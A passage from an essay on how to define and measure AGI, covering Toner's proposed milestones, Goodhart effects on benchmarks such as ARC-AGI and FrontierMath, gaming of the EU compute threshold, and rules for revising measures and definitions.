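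This argument is convincing for a hospital that wants software to read X-rays, because the hospital can say what it needs without mentioning AGI. It is less convincing for a company building one model for thousands of uses, many of them not yet thought of. Such a company can't list all its goals in advance, though it could say which uses it will test first. If researchers do want a single overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. These methods help with a particular product, but people also disagree about which needs matter most.

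Their proposal is about what researchers should aim for, so it can't settle whether AGI has arrived or when it will. Toner's proposal is more useful for those questions. She recommends naming the milestone that you think will change the world, and saying why:

| Milestone | Why it would matter | How easily could we tell? |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is fully automated | It could start an intelligence explosion | Fairly easily from inside a company, less so from outside |
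| AI is as adaptable as people | Huge numbers of people could permanently lose their jobs | Not easily, because people differ in how adaptable they are |
| AI no longer needs people for energy or chips | It could do without us | Probably easily, but perhaps too late |
| AI is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | We should treat it very differently | Nobody has an agreed test |

The milestones and reasons are Toner's, and the last column shows that we can't always decide whether a milestone has been met, even when it is specific. She also suggests more vivid examples, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Anyone could recognise that from the statistics, but a government that waited for it would act far too late.

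### When the proxy becomes the target

An exact measure can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, an effect often called Goodhart's law. A company could stop training just below the EU's threshold and instead use more computing power when the model answers questions. Ng similarly complains that developers end up tuning their models to benchmarks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to resist memorisation, does more good than harm once companies and journalists treat it as a race. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of another benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to the test questions while working on o3. This makes o3's good result harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the result was unearned.

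Aguilera Briones warns that a government adopting a foreign index of "AI maturity" may start spending public money to raise its score, whether or not the index measures what its citizens need.

A measure of AI needs more protection than a thermometer does, even if scientists have always begun with imperfect measures and improved them. Investing in the result doesn't change the temperature at which water boils, but companies can adapt to a measure of AI and may profit from the reading.

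Rules for changing the measure can provide some of that protection. Aguilera Briones recommends publishing each version, applying changes only to future results, and keeping old results interpretable. Changing the measure has drawbacks even when it is done well. ARC Prize openly replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one, but scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so progress over several years became more difficult to follow.

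People also need to know who can change a definition. Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their clause because both had signed it, while the public had no say. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold for everyone, but only through a public procedure. If the Act had no threshold, officials would have to argue over each model separately, often after its release and with the developer holding most of the evidence. Even if a threshold misclassifies some models, developers know in advance when to notify the Commission.
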